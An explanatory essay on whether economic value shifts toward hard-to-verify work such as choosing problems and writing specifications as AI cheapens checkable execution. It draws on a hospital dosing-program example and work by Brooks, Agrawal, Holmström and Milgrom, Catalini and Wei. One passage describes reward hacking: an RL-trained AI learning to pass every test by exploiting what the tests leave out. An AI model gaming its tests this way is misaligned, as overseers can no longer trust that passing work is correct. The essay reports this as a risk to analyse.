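# Does the Economic Value of Work Lie in the Parts That Are Hard to Check?

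## What "checkable" and "valuable" mean here

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do best at work whose results are easy to check, such as computer code that has to pass a set of tests. As that work becomes cheaper, economists and AI researchers have begun to argue about the value of other paid work. Some expect value to move to the parts of work that are hard to check, above all deciding what to do and recognising a good result. Others think that those parts are small, or that machines will learn them too. Both "checkable" and "valuable" have several meanings, and whether a claim is true can depend on which meaning is used.

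If a hospital wants a program to compute drug doses, somebody has to choose the problem, including which drugs and patients to cover and whether wrong doses deserve more attention than late ones. Somebody also has to state what a correct dose is. A programmer writes the code, somebody checks it, and the hospital decides whether to use the program for patients.

Writing the code is execution, which means producing an output once somebody has fixed the goal and the standard of success. A statement of what a correct dose is counts as a specification if it is explicit enough to check the program against. Choosing the problem, writing the specification and deciding to use the program all take judgment, which is deciding what is worth doing and what counts as good where no agreed procedure settles it. Judgment includes taste, the ability to tell better options from worse ones without a stated rule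 and before results are in. A pharmacist uses taste when she distrusts one row of a dose table before she can explain why. Checking, or verification, means finding out whether a piece of work is right, by any method from a mechanical proof check to an expert's opinion.

A machine can check the code against the specification. It can also catch some faults in the specification, such as two rules that contradict each other or a body weight for which no rule gives a dose. But it cannot verify from the specification alone that the stated dose is the one patients need. The choice of problem has no written standard to check it against. A machine can tally the evidence on whether to use the program, but the hospital has to decide how much risk to accept.

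Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (software as a medical device). They say someone must first write down what "correct" means, precisely enough to reason about, and only then can a tool relate that statement to the program. Several of them work for a company that specialises in such tools, so they have a reason to emphasise the second step. But their paper includes a quality specialist's warning that a proof is only as good as the requirements and model behind it.

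### Grades of checkability

The strongest check is a formal proof. A proof of this kind is a certificate, that is, evidence supplied with an answer that lets a fixed procedure confirm it without trusting whoever produced it. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, built one for a neural network (a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules) that picks doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. Their specification sets a ceiling L on the concentration in the blood. Let c be the concentration just before a dose, and a(t) the concentration which that dose adds after time t. Whenever c is at or below L, the network must pick a dose such that

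c + a(t) ≤ L for every t.

Each dose that meets this condition leaves the patient at or below the ceiling when the next dose is due, as long as the doses are far enough apart for the earlier one to have peaked. The ceiling therefore holds for a course of treatment of any length. No set of test runs could establish this, because only a finite number of doses can be tested.

The proof takes the value of L as given. The formula for a(t) treats the body as a single well-mixed container and assumes that the patient swallows the drug, although hospitals normally give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections. Part of the proof also relies on an automated solver, and a bug in the solver could invalidate the result. Most importantly for the hospital, the ceiling only rules out overdose, so a network that gave every patient almost none of the drug would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues trained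 their network to demonstrate the method and did not evaluate how well it treats patients. The highest grade of checkability therefore applies here to only one small part of what a doctor means by a correct dose.

Proof can still be useful on real systems. *GlucOS* (2024) describes an automated insulin-delivery system whose developers found and fixed nine bugs in their own code through formal verification. But their reasoning needed a variable for the user's true biological state, which the running software does not have access to.

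The next grade down is an executable test, which runs the program on chosen inputs and compares its answers with the right ones. In *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose*, Huckvale, Adomaviciute and colleagues (2015) examined 46 calculators for people with diabetes. They could identify the formula in 21 and ran those on combinations of input values; 3 of the 21 did not follow their own formula. Of all 46, 17 failed to update their answer reliably when the inputs changed. A machine can find these failures of execution unaided. But 22 of the 46 broke basic clinical assumptions, for example by treating a missing blood glucose reading as zero. Such code may do exactly what its developer intended, and a test finds the fault only if somebody who understands diabetes has written down the right answer. The apps are more than ten years old, so their error rates are probably a poor guide to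 current software, but the distinction between wrong code and a wrong specification still applies.

The hospital can measure what happens when people use the program, instead of comparing its answers with a stated rule. The findings then depend on which outcome it measures. In *Effect of a Mobile App on Medication Errors*, a trial with simulated resuscitations of children, teams gave a wrong dose 51.5% of the time with conventional methods and 26.4% with a dosing app. Counting wrong doses assumes that the correct dose is known. *Clinical Use of Bayesian Model-Informed Precision Dosing in Routine Practice* (Alghamdi, 2026) reviewed 15 studies of dosing software, 11 of them on vancomycin. The software helped doctors bring drug levels into the target range, but only some of the studies reported that patients did better, and the review did not formally assess the studies for bias.

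The DOLPHIN trial, which ran in eight Dutch intensive care units from 2018 to 2021, addressed the harder question of whether patients do better when software and blood measurements guide their antibiotic doses than when they get standard doses. *Exploring the Impact of Model-Informed Precision Dosing on Procalcitonin Concentrations* (Dräger, Ewoldt and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two groups did not differ in length of stay in intensive care or in mortality, though the great variety of patients may have masked a benefit. These studies covered different software and different patients, so they do not contradict one another. But they make it risky to assume that software that scores well on a quick measure will also do well on the slow one, which the hospital cares about most.

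Much office work has no outcome that anybody could measure in time to be useful. For such work, a grader can use a written rubric, a list of criteria for good work. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will come with a checklist of properties that several language models have confirmed, and that the practice will spread from mathematics and programming to the rest of knowledge work. His sample checklist covers factual accuracy, logical consistency, the novelty of the central idea and readability. The hospital could ask for a similar checklist with the program's manual. Some items on such a list are easier to check than others, because anyone can point to a contradiction on the page, while a judgment about novelty is closer to the grader's opinion.

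The weakest check is the opinion of experts who disagree with each other. *Development of the Swiss Database for dosing medicinal products in pediatrics* (Tilen, Panis and colleagues, 2021) reports the doses that eight Swiss children's hospitals recommended for gentamicin, an antibiotic that can harm the kidneys and hearing. Two hospitals gave 7.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight once a day. Another gave 1.0 or 2.5 milligrams per kilogram every eight hours, depending on how severe the infection was. One did not use the drug. The standard handbooks also disagreed. A program that exactly reproduced one hospital's doses would have been marked wrong at some of the others.

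### Checkability is a cost

The Swiss hospitals then sought a single recommendation for each drug and use. A coordinator gathered the existing doses, reviewed the literature and proposed a recommendation. Eight specialists accepted it or amended it with reasons, and the rounds continued until all eight agreed. Of 105 proposals, 27 passed in the first round, 71 took two or three rounds, 4 took more than three, and 3 never reached agreement. For gentamicin, the coordinator proposed 7.5 milligrams per kilogram once a day with a daily maximum. The specialists objected that there was little evidence for the maximum, and it was left out of the published recommendation.

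The project produced 102 recommendations that hospitals can download. For those doses, checking a program now means looking up the answer. The lookup takes little effort because the specialists did the hard work beforehand, but any mistake they agreed on carries over into the check.

How checkable a task is therefore depends on how much someone has already spent preparing to check it. Suppose that checking one answer from scratch costs u, preparing an answer key costs F, and each check with the key costs v. Over n answers, the key saves money when F + nv is less than nu, or when n exceeds F/(u − v). Hospitals consult a national dose table so often that preparing one should easily save money. But a hospital decides only once whether to adopt a particular program, and preparing a key for a single use seldom saves money. Much of what people call judgment consists of decisions that come up only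 once or a few times.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model a related idea. They compare the cost of automating work, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, with the cost of verifying it, which doesn't fall as fast because it is limited by human time and experience. The dose table suggests that the cost of verifying can also fall a long way when the same question recurs, and Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in reference data of that sort.

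In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) connects the effort of checking with the progress of AI. He uses "asymmetry of verification" to mean that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anybody can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people takes years. Wei adds that preparation, such as writing an answer key or good test cases, can make a task easier to check.

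Whether a problem is checkable also depends on who has the answer. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with test cases, from problems that people can check only if they have the answer. Without the answer, checking a solution to a competition mathematics problem is almost as hard as solving it. A developer can therefore train a model on problems with known answers, and users can then ask it questions that nobody has the answers to.

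Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many checks can run at the same time;
- the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
- the check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond passing or failing them.

Code that has to reproduce the Swiss dose table has the first four properties, at least if quality means agreement with the table. It also has the fifth if someone measures the share of doses it gets right. The DOLPHIN trial took about three years to make one comparison, and differences between patients may have made the result less clear.

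Wei derives his verifier's law from these properties: the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how checkable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. The mechanism is reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well, so it needs a way to score them. Fast, plentiful and accurate scores give the model more to learn from in the same time.

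Wei offers benchmarks, the standard test sets on which researchers compare AI systems, as evidence, since most are easy to check and AI has solved most of them so far. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei himself remarks, a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few cases that could count against the law. He also gives no scale for either quantity, so "proportional" is only a figure of speech. Tasks like factoring very large numbers are awkward cases for the law. Anybody with a computer can check a proposed answer by multiplication, but no known method for ordinary computers finds the factors quickly, and a wrong guess gives almost no hint of how to improve it. The law allows for such cases through its condition that the task be solvable and through the fifth property. It is safer to read the law as a strong tendency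 in which work AI will learn to do, which is a separate matter from what that work will then be worth.

### Four meanings of "value"

Suppose the dose program takes 800 hours of coding at $60 an hour, and 200 hours in which a clinical pharmacist, at $150 an hour, chooses the drugs, writes the specification and judges the results. An AI tool then cuts the coding to 80 hours and changes nothing else. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the difference between a kind of work's share of the hours and its share of the wage bill, or total pay, which people in this debate often confuse.

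| | Coding | Pharmacist's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Hours before | 800 (80%) | 200 (20%) |
| Wage bill before | $48,000 (62%) | $30,000 (38%) |
| Hours after | 80 (29%) | 200 (71%) |
| Wage bill after | $4,800 (14%) | $30,000 (86%) |

Before the tool arrives, coding makes up 80% of the work by hours and 62% by pay, and both figures are equally correct. Afterwards, judgment's share of the wage bill is more than twice as large, but the pharmacist earns the same as before. A rising share therefore doesn't prove that judgment has become more valuable, which would require her pay or the demand for her time to rise.

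The value of one more unit is a third quantity. Once the code passes every test, another hour of coding adds almost nothing, while another hour from the pharmacist might catch a ceiling that somebody set too high. If the specification were finished and the code half-written, the reverse would be true. People pay little for water, which they cannot live without, and a great deal for diamonds, which they can easily live without. Adam Smith made this puzzle famous, and economists explain it by the fact that price follows the value of one more unit. The total value of water is immense, but most people have plenty, so another litre adds little. Diamonds are scarce, so one more still commands a high price. The price of code could likewise fall close to nothing, even though its total value would be as large as ever because the hospital could not compute a single dose without it.

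Rent, the fourth quantity, is income above the minimum needed to get someone to supply something. If the pharmacist would have done the job for $100 an hour, then $50 of her $150 is rent, or $10,000 over the whole project. Rent goes to whoever holds something scarce that others cannot quickly copy, who need not be a person with good taste. Catalini and colleagues expect that as measurable execution becomes cheap, rents will move to trusted reference data, reliable records of where an output came from, and those willing to carry the liability when the output fails. In the hospital's case, the rent could go to the owner of the dose table and the insurer, leaving the pharmacist no better off. This prediction comes from a theoretical model, and nobody has yet confirmed it by measurement. It also differs from the claim that value moves to whatever is hard to check, because much of what is scarce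 in the model is the capacity to check.

### The two positions

According to the first position, AI makes checkable work cheap, and value moves to the work that remains hard to check: choosing problems, stating what is wanted, and exercising taste and judgment. On this view, execution and judgment are complements, meaning that more of one raises the value of the other, so people with good judgment will earn more as execution becomes abundant.

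Defenders of the second position answer that most paid work consists of steps that somebody can check, so AI trained on such steps can do the work that accounts for most wages. They see judgment as either a small part of the work or a skill that models can learn from examples and results.

The answer matters for proof-based oversight, the policy of accepting an AI system's output only when it comes with a proof that a trusted checker accepts. This policy can cover only work for which somebody can write a specification. If much of the economy's value lies in other work, the policy would leave that value unprotected.

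## The case that judgment carries most of the value

Some people expect value to move to judgment, for several different reasons. A software engineer argued in 1986 that deciding what a program should do is harder than writing it. Economists have since made related arguments about decisions, pay and, in 2026, the cost of checking what machines produce. Some of these arguments are stronger than others, and the most recent contradicts part of an earlier one.

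### Deciding what to build

Computer scientist Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, claimed in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that no single development in technology or management promised even a tenfold gain in software productivity within a decade. He divided the work of making software into essential and accidental tasks. The accidental (meaning incidental) tasks include expressing a program in a programming language and making it run within the limits of a machine. The essential task is to work out the structure that the code expresses, including the data, the relationships among them and the algorithms. Brooks thought that specifying, designing and testing this structure was the hard part of building software, and that the hardest single step was deciding precisely what to build.

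In the hospital's dose program, the structure is how age, weight, kidney function and the time since the last dose together determine the next dose. It stays the same whichever language the programmer uses. Brooks gave four reasons why such structures remain difficult. They have many interacting parts. They have to conform to arrangements that other people made, such as the units in the hospital's records. They have to change whenever the guidelines change, and nobody can draw a picture that shows a whole structure.

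The rest of his argument is arithmetic. If a fraction a of all effort is accidental and a tool removes every hour of it, the same work takes 1 − a of the time, so productivity rises by a factor of

1/(1 − a).

A tenfold gain requires the accidental share of the work, a, to be at least 0.9. Brooks doubted that it was still that large, because better languages and easier access to computers had already removed much of the accidental work. He did not measure the share, but in *"No Silver Bullet" Refired* (1995) he put it at about half or less, which he said was only his opinion. If the share is half, a tool that eliminated all accidental work could at most double productivity.

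The invented figures for the dose program show a similar pattern. The AI tool cuts the total from 1,000 hours to 280, which raises productivity by a factor of about 3.6. A tool that removed coding altogether would raise it by a factor of 5. But some of the 800 hours of coding are spent choosing algorithms and data structures, which Brooks counted as essential. If only 400 hours are accidental in his sense, removing them raises productivity by a factor of less than 1.7.

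The arithmetic is still correct, but it has less force than it had in 1986, because AI tools aren't limited to accidental tasks. They also propose data structures, choose algorithms and write tests. The hours that a tool doesn't reduce limit the productivity gain, and these need not be the hours that Brooks called essential. If the AI tool also halved the pharmacist's 200 hours, say by drafting a specification for her to correct, the gain would be 1,000/180, or about 5.6. A narrower version of his argument seems to survive. A tool can propose what the dose program should do, but somebody has to tell it which risks the hospital's staff are willing to run.

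Firms can also avoid the essential work by using somebody else's. The programmer Brad Cox disagreed with the main conclusion of Brooks's article and founded a company based on that disagreement. He wanted a market in reusable software components. Brooks also advised firms to buy software instead of building it where they could. A hospital that licenses an existing dose program pays for a share of decisions that others have already made, much as it does when it downloads the Swiss dose table. Deciding what to build may therefore be the hardest part of making a program but still a small part of what each user pays for.

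Brooks wrote about effort. His argument helps explain why cheap code does not make software projects equally cheap, but it does not show that the people who decide what to build will earn more.

### Working out what outcomes are worth

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) treats recent AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction, which it defines as using known information to generate new information. It defines judgment more narrowly than most people do, as working out what each action is worth in each situation. For example, a doctor can use a prediction of how likely a tumour is to be malignant, but still needs judgment to decide how bad an unnecessary biopsy would be compared with a missed cancer.

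Their simplest example is a bank that has to approve or refuse credit card payments. The figures below are only illustrative.

| | Payment is legitimate | Payment is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | gain $3 | lose $200 |
| Refuse | lose $10 or $50 | $0 |

The bank doesn't know what it loses by refusing an honest customer. The loss is $10 if the customer only complains and $50 if many such customers leave. Suppose that 10 payments in every 1,000 are fraudulent and the bank can't tell which. Approving everything earns $970, and refusing everything loses thousands of dollars under either figure. The bank should approve everything in both cases, so it would gain nothing by finding out which figure is right.

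Now the bank gets a prediction system that flags 100 of the payments, including all 10 frauds. Approving the flagged payments loses $1,730. Refusing them loses $900 if an annoyed customer costs $10, and $4,500 if the cost is $50. The bank should therefore refuse them if the cost is $10 and approve them if it is $50. Guessing wrong loses an extra $830 in the first case and $2,770 in the second, so the prediction system has made it worthwhile to find out what an annoyed customer costs.

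But better prediction does not increase the value of judgment indefinitely. If the system identified exactly the 10 frauds, the bank would refuse those and approve the rest, regardless of what an annoyed customer costs. Judging that cost would again be worth nothing. In this example, judgment is most useful when the system can tell which cases are more likely to be fraud but cannot identify the frauds with certainty.

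*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* models a harder problem, in which the right action is unclear even to someone who knows the situation for certain. Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely conditions. The standard treatment is worth 6 in either. An aggressive treatment is worth either 10 or 0 in each condition, and the doctor initially considers the two values equally likely. To find out which is right for a given condition, she has to think through what the side effects and the extra years would mean to this patient. If thinking takes no time, the average results are as follows.

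| | Without judgment | With judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Without prediction | 6 | 7 |
| With prediction | 6 | 8 |

With a diagnosis alone, the doctor still chooses the standard treatment, because the aggressive one still averages 5. Judgment alone helps only when the aggressive treatment is better for both conditions, which happens a quarter of the time. With both a diagnosis and judgment, she uses the aggressive treatment whenever it is better for the patient's condition. Judgment therefore adds 1 without a diagnosis and 2 with one, so prediction and judgment are complements here.

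Thinking takes time, however, and Agrawal and colleagues prove that above a certain speed, better judgment makes prediction less valuable, so the two become substitutes. Let q be the fraction of a treatment's value that is left after the doctor has thought about one condition. In the example, prediction adds 0.4 when q is 0.8 and about 1.17 when q is 0.94, but only 1 when q is 1. A slow thinker benefits from a diagnosis because she can spend all her effort on the condition the patient has. A very fast thinker would have considered both conditions anyway, so a diagnosis saves her less.

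In an earlier paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) also qualify the general claim that AI makes judgment more valuable. They find that better prediction raises the returns to some types of judgment and lowers the returns to others. They also find that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them.

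The most vulnerable assumption in the 2019 model is that only people can judge. Agrawal and colleagues justified it by saying that no AI at the time could infer preferences that exist only in people's heads. Developers now train models on people's ratings of outputs, which gives the models at least a rough substitute for those preferences. The 2019 paper also describes how people can transfer judgment to machines. Once somebody has worked out the best action for a common situation, a programmer can write it as a rule. Machines can also handle situations too rare or obscure to predict by applying a safe default. That leaves people with the situations that machines can identify but nobody has yet written a rule for. Whenever people decide such a case, somebody can study the decision and turn it into a rule.

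The model also leaves open who receives the value of judgment. When a machine reads the scan, the treating doctor may be better placed than the radiologist to decide on a biopsy. The value of judgment could then rise while the radiologist's pay falls.

### Why important work is often on flat pay

Judgment that nobody can write down as a rule is also hard to write into a contract. Agrawal and colleagues therefore speculate that, as prediction improves, employers will rely less on objective measures of performance. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmström and Milgrom explained why an employer might give up such measures even when they are perfectly accurate.

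Suppose that the hospital's pharmacist divides her time between two tasks after the dose program goes into use. One is to clear reported faults, which the hospital can count. The other is to look for doses that the specification gets wrong, which it cannot count, since an hour spent finding nothing may have been an hour of careful work. Let x be her hours on the faults and y her hours on the doses. An hour of either tires her equally, and her pay is

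w + bx,

where w is a fixed salary and b is a bonus for each hour's worth of cleared faults. If she moves an hour from the doses to the faults, she works no harder and earns b more. If that is all she cares about, any bonus above zero is enough to move all her time to the faults. Without a bonus she has no reason to prefer either task, and she will divide her time as the hospital asks. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people do a certain amount of work without extra pay, because they like it or find idleness dull.

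If both tasks are indispensable, the hospital's benefit could be xy, the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other. Economists' model of O-ring production works similarly, in that one failed step ruins the whole product. On a flat salary the pharmacist works 40 hours, 20 on each task, and the benefit is 20 × 20 = 400. A bonus for cleared faults might get her to work 50 hours, but she would spend them all on clearing faults, and the benefit would be 50 × 0 = 0. The hospital does better with flat pay, even though it can count cleared faults without error, because it has no count for the other task.

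The assumptions make the result extreme. A pharmacist who cares about patients would not stop attending to the doses for a small bonus. And if each task were useful without the other, a bonus might be worth offering even if it led to some neglect of the uncounted task. The general point holds as long as the two tasks compete for the same hours and the uncounted one matters a good deal.

This is a good reason not to assume that unmeasured work has little value. An employer may choose flat pay because the unmeasured part of a job is too important to put at risk. But employers also use flat pay to protect workers from bad luck when results depend on events outside their control, or because counting output is a nuisance. The unmeasured part also doesn't have to be judgment. It may be patience with customers or care with expensive equipment, which are ways of executing a task well. The argument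 shows that some unmeasured work is necessary, but not how much of the wage bill goes to judgment.

Holmström and Milgrom also recommend dividing jobs by how easily an employer can measure the work. One person does the countable tasks and gets a bonus, and another does the rest for a salary. An AI system that clears the faults would divide the work in much the same way. The pharmacist could then spend all her time on the doses, without a bonus to distract her. But the distortion would not disappear. Catalini and colleagues apply the same logic to AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision. A model trained by reinforcement learning can learn to raise its score in ways its developers never wanted. The hospital might get a program that passes every test partly because the AI system has learned what the tests leave out.

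### When checking becomes the scarce input

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, human attention is the scarce resource. The paper describes each task by two costs. The cost to automate is

c_A = H/(K × (A + P)),

where H is the complexity of the task, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is the private knowledge of the firm. The cost to verify is

c_H = w × t/S,

where w is the wage of the expert who checks, t is the time before a mistake would show, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. A machine takes over a task when c_A is below the human wage. People can afford to verify the result when c_H is below a budget B, which is the most that anybody is willing to pay for the check.

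The time t matters most in the second formula. A failed test shows a coding mistake within seconds, while a trial may take three years to show that a dosing rule does no good. Since the cost is proportional to t, waiting three years costs about 1,100 times as much as waiting a day. Nobody pays an expert to sit and wait for a trial, but Catalini and colleagues say the cost represents the approver's responsibility for the work until the result is known. This is reasonable, but they do not show that the cost of responsibility grows in proportion to time, or that it depends on the expert's hourly wage.

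The two costs divide work into four regimes. The paper doesn't discuss the dose program, so where its steps are placed below is an interpretation.

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone: writing the code and testing it against the specification | Runaway Risk Zone: drafting a specification for drugs with no agreed doses |
| Costly to automate | Human Artisan Zone: getting specialists to agree on a dose | Pure Tacit Zone: choosing the problem and deciding to use the program |

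A language model can draft a plausible dosing specification in minutes, but it may take years to find out whether patients do well on the specified doses. Where an agreed dose table exists, the step moves into the Safe Industrial Zone. A machine cannot consent on the specialists' behalf, although anyone can check whether they have consented.

If AI systems become good at suggesting what the hospital should work on, choosing the problem will become cheap to automate but no easier to verify. It will then move from the Pure Tacit Zone to the Runaway Risk Zone, where a firm can save money by accepting the AI's suggestion without checking it.

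The paper sums up the danger in a single number, the measurability gap, which is the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. Suppose there are ten equally important tasks, of which machines can do seven and people can verify five. The gap is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. But if the five verifiable tasks include the three that machines cannot do, people can verify only two of the machines' seven tasks. Machines then do half of all tasks without anyone being able to afford to verify them, a much bigger problem than the gap of 0.2 suggests. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the risk comes from the tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone, and they use the gap as an approximation that improves as machines take over nearly all tasks.

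They expect the gap to widen because automation also reduces the supply of people who can check. In the simplest version of their model, experience settles at

S = (routine work + deliberate practice)/d,

where d is the rate at which experience fades. If pharmacists spend 30 hours a week on routine work and 10 on practice, and automation cuts the routine work to 10, their experience eventually falls by half and the cost to verify doubles. The paper calls this the missing junior loop, because juniors no longer get the routine work from which they would have learned to be experts. Its "codifier's curse" affects senior staff, whose corrections become training data for the systems that may replace them. In the model, more deliberate practice makes up for the lost routine work, and Catalini and colleagues recommend simulated training for that purpose.

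### Judgment or verification?

This account conflicts with the argument from prediction and judgment, although both imply that something human becomes scarce as machines improve. In more recent work, which Catalini and colleagues discuss, Agrawal and his co-authors argue that AI replaces the effort of implementing an improvement and complements the judgment people use to find where one is possible. Catalini and colleagues expect AI agents to acquire that kind of judgment too, by simulating the consequences of different actions. In their view, people stay scarce because somebody has to confirm that an agent did the right thing and answer for it if it did not.

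A pharmacist may be able to recognise a bad specification, but if a hundred agents each produce a specification every day, she cannot read them all. The scarce resource is then people's capacity to check outputs, and a machine with excellent judgment would not remove that scarcity unless people had grounds to trust it without checking. A long record of good results could provide those grounds, but it would take time to build. It seems unclear whether such a record would relieve experts of most of the checking or only the routine part.

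Even if verification is scarce, employers may not pay much for it. In the model, a firm sets its verification budget by comparing the cost of checking with the losses it would bear itself. If patients or taxpayers bear most of the losses from a bad dose, the firm spends little on checking and uses the machine's output anyway. Higher pay for verification therefore depends on courts, regulators and insurers making firms responsible for their failures. Where they do not, verification could be poorly paid even if it is very valuable to society.

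The production formula in the model also gives less support than one might expect to the claim that value moves to verification. It combines measurable work, done by people or verified machines, with non-measurable work, done by people who steer and check:

labour input = (non-measurable capacity)^(1−α) × (measurable capacity)^α.

Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. If employers pay each kind of capacity what its last unit adds, non-measurable capacity receives the share 1 − α of labour income, no matter how abundant the other kind becomes. With α at 0.6, that share is 40% both before and after automation. An hour of checking earns more because total output grows, and checking makes up more of the human wage bill because machines take over the measurable part. But the share of all income that goes to steering and checking doesn't rise. Catalini and colleagues chose the formula because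 it is easy to work with, and another formula could give a different answer.

The paper does not fit its core model to data. The wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power are inputs. The paths in the figures come from parameter values chosen for illustration, so they show what could happen under the assumptions and are not forecasts. The paper does cite outside evidence, including a fall in the employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI. That is consistent with a missing junior loop, but it doesn't measure whether people's ability to check has declined. The paper also points out that the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. Wei's verifier's law would also predict this pattern, but because such tasks are easier to train AI on.

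Catalini and colleagues accept that using AI systems to relieve a shortage of human checkers would be cheap, but they warn that a checker built like the system it checks will tend to make the same mistakes. They represent this with a penalty that they assume is large. A hospital could reduce the problem by using different kinds of checkers, such as a second model trained on other data, a fixed set of known doses and a pharmacist who reviews a random sample. How much this would help depends on how often the checkers miss the same errors, which people can measure. Much of the paper's pessimism about AI checkers depends on that rate.

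Catalini and colleagues' proposal for cryptographic provenance, meaning tamper-evident records of which model produced an output, from what data and with whose approval, deserves more suspicion than the paper's other remedies. They say that cryptographic systems and cryptocurrencies are the easiest way to make such records checkable by machine. Christian Catalini has long-standing ties to that industry. MIT Sloan's faculty page, *Christian Catalini*, lists him as the founder of the MIT Cryptoeconomics Lab, a co-founder of the payments company Lightspark and a co-creator of Diem, the digital currency project that Facebook started under the name Libra. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to examine what provenance can do. A signed record could prove that a named pharmacist approved a dose table and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the doses are right.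 A hospital can also keep signed records without using a cryptocurrency.

Catalini and colleagues reclassify a check as execution once it becomes mechanical, as when a test replaces a reviewer. Non-measurable work is then whatever machines cannot yet measure, so it is partly true by definition that people remain necessary for it. Showing that this work carries most of the value would require an estimate of how large it is, which their model does not provide.

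## The case that most work consists of checkable steps

The argument that AI can take over most paid work runs roughly as follows. Most paid hours go to working toward goals that somebody has already set, and few people spend much time choosing problems. Expert jobs break into smaller tasks that are easier to check than the whole job. People can build checks where none exist. Much of what people call taste is knowledge that nobody has written down. Frontier research, which depends heavily on choosing good problems, is a small part of the economy.

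Different essays defend different parts of this argument. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, links how easily work can be automated to how easily it can be checked. The founders of Mechanize, a company that makes training tasks for AI, argue that people can build the missing checks and pass on experts' unwritten knowledge. Two of them, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, also argue that research contributes less to the economy than people assume. These essays do not argue that choosing problems takes few hours, or that the parts of a job are easier to check than the whole. The argument needs both claims, and there is a reasonable case for each.

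### How much time goes to choosing

If a manager spends four hours a week setting goals for ten people, and all eleven work 40 hours, setting goals takes 4 of the 440 hours, or less than 1%. Similarly, a few meetings at the hospital about which drugs the dose program should cover can settle a whole team's work for months.

This count leaves out small choices. A nurse decides which of two patients to see first, and a programmer decides whether to spend an hour investigating a strange result. Nobody records these decisions on a timesheet, and in some jobs they come up all day. The claim that choosing takes few hours is plausible for large decisions but much less certain for small ones.

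Erdil and Barnett made the case about research in 2025, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They were responding to the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who in their reading expect AI to change the economy mainly through research and development (R&D). US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Private R&D accounted for around 0.2 percentage points of that, and Erdil and Barnett attribute about as much again to public R&D, which brings the total to about a fifth of the growth. Roughly half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and other capital, and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so a company seeking to earn money from automation should start with ordinary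 jobs.

They consider the objection that the data understate the value of R&D because many of its benefits go to firms that did not pay for it. Even assuming that R&D drives all growth in total factor productivity (the growth in output that more labour and capital do not explain), they calculate that 1% more R&D spending would raise output by about 0.3%, compared with about 0.6% for 1% more labour.

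These numbers are good evidence about where AI companies will find revenue, but weaker evidence that judgment is a small part of value. If research labour receives about a twentieth as much pay as labour in general while R&D accounts for a fifth of productivity growth, pay seems to understate what research contributes. R&D is also a poor stand-in for judgment, since plenty of judgment is exercised outside research and many research tasks involve little choice of problems. Erdil and Barnett went through 14 tasks of medical scientists and guessed that only six required abstract reasoning alone. The others included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples, which take skill but don't involve much choice of problems. Erdil and Barnett also never claim that ordinary work is easy to check, so their essay supports the conclusion about AI replacing most labour but not the claim that checkability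 is the reason.

### Splitting a job into parts

Checking parts separately can save a lot of effort. Suppose the dose program must handle 20 ways of recording a patient's weight, 20 kinds of patient and 20 ways of entering an order. Testing every combination takes 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 tests. If a separate part of the program handles each of these and the parts don't affect one another, 20 + 20 + 20 = 60 tests are enough. A person who checks one part also needs to understand only that part, and a failed test shows which part contains the mistake.

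Splitting a job into finer steps can also make judgment look like a smaller part of it. The dose program example treated all 200 of the pharmacist's hours as judgment. The table below divides the same 1,000 hours more finely, at the same hourly rates. All the hours are invented.

| Step | Hours | Pay | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the drugs and patients | 20 | $3,000 | No agreed standard |
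| Look up published doses | 60 | $9,000 | Compare with the sources |
| Write the dose rules | 80 | $12,000 | Partial: a machine can find gaps and contradictions |
| Read patient records | 250 | $15,000 | Test records with known contents |
| Compute the doses | 150 | $9,000 | The agreed dose table |
| Build the screens | 250 | $15,000 | Scripted orders and a rubric |
| Connect the hospital's systems | 150 | $9,000 | A trial run on copies of the systems |
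| Judge the results and decide on use | 40 | $6,000 | No agreed standard |

Counting dose lookups as checkable leaves 140 hours of judgment, which is 14% of the hours and 27% of the pay, down from 20% and 38%. If someone found a way to check the dose rules too, judgment would fall to 60 hours, or 6% of the hours and about 12% of the pay.

A defender of this view could keep dividing the work into smaller steps. Writing the dose rules includes converting units and copying limits from handbooks, both of which are easy to check. Most of the remaining difficulty may lie in the few cases where the handbooks disagree. The same is probably true of many expert jobs, where people such as pharmacists and lawyers are paid an expert's hourly rate for a good deal of routine work.

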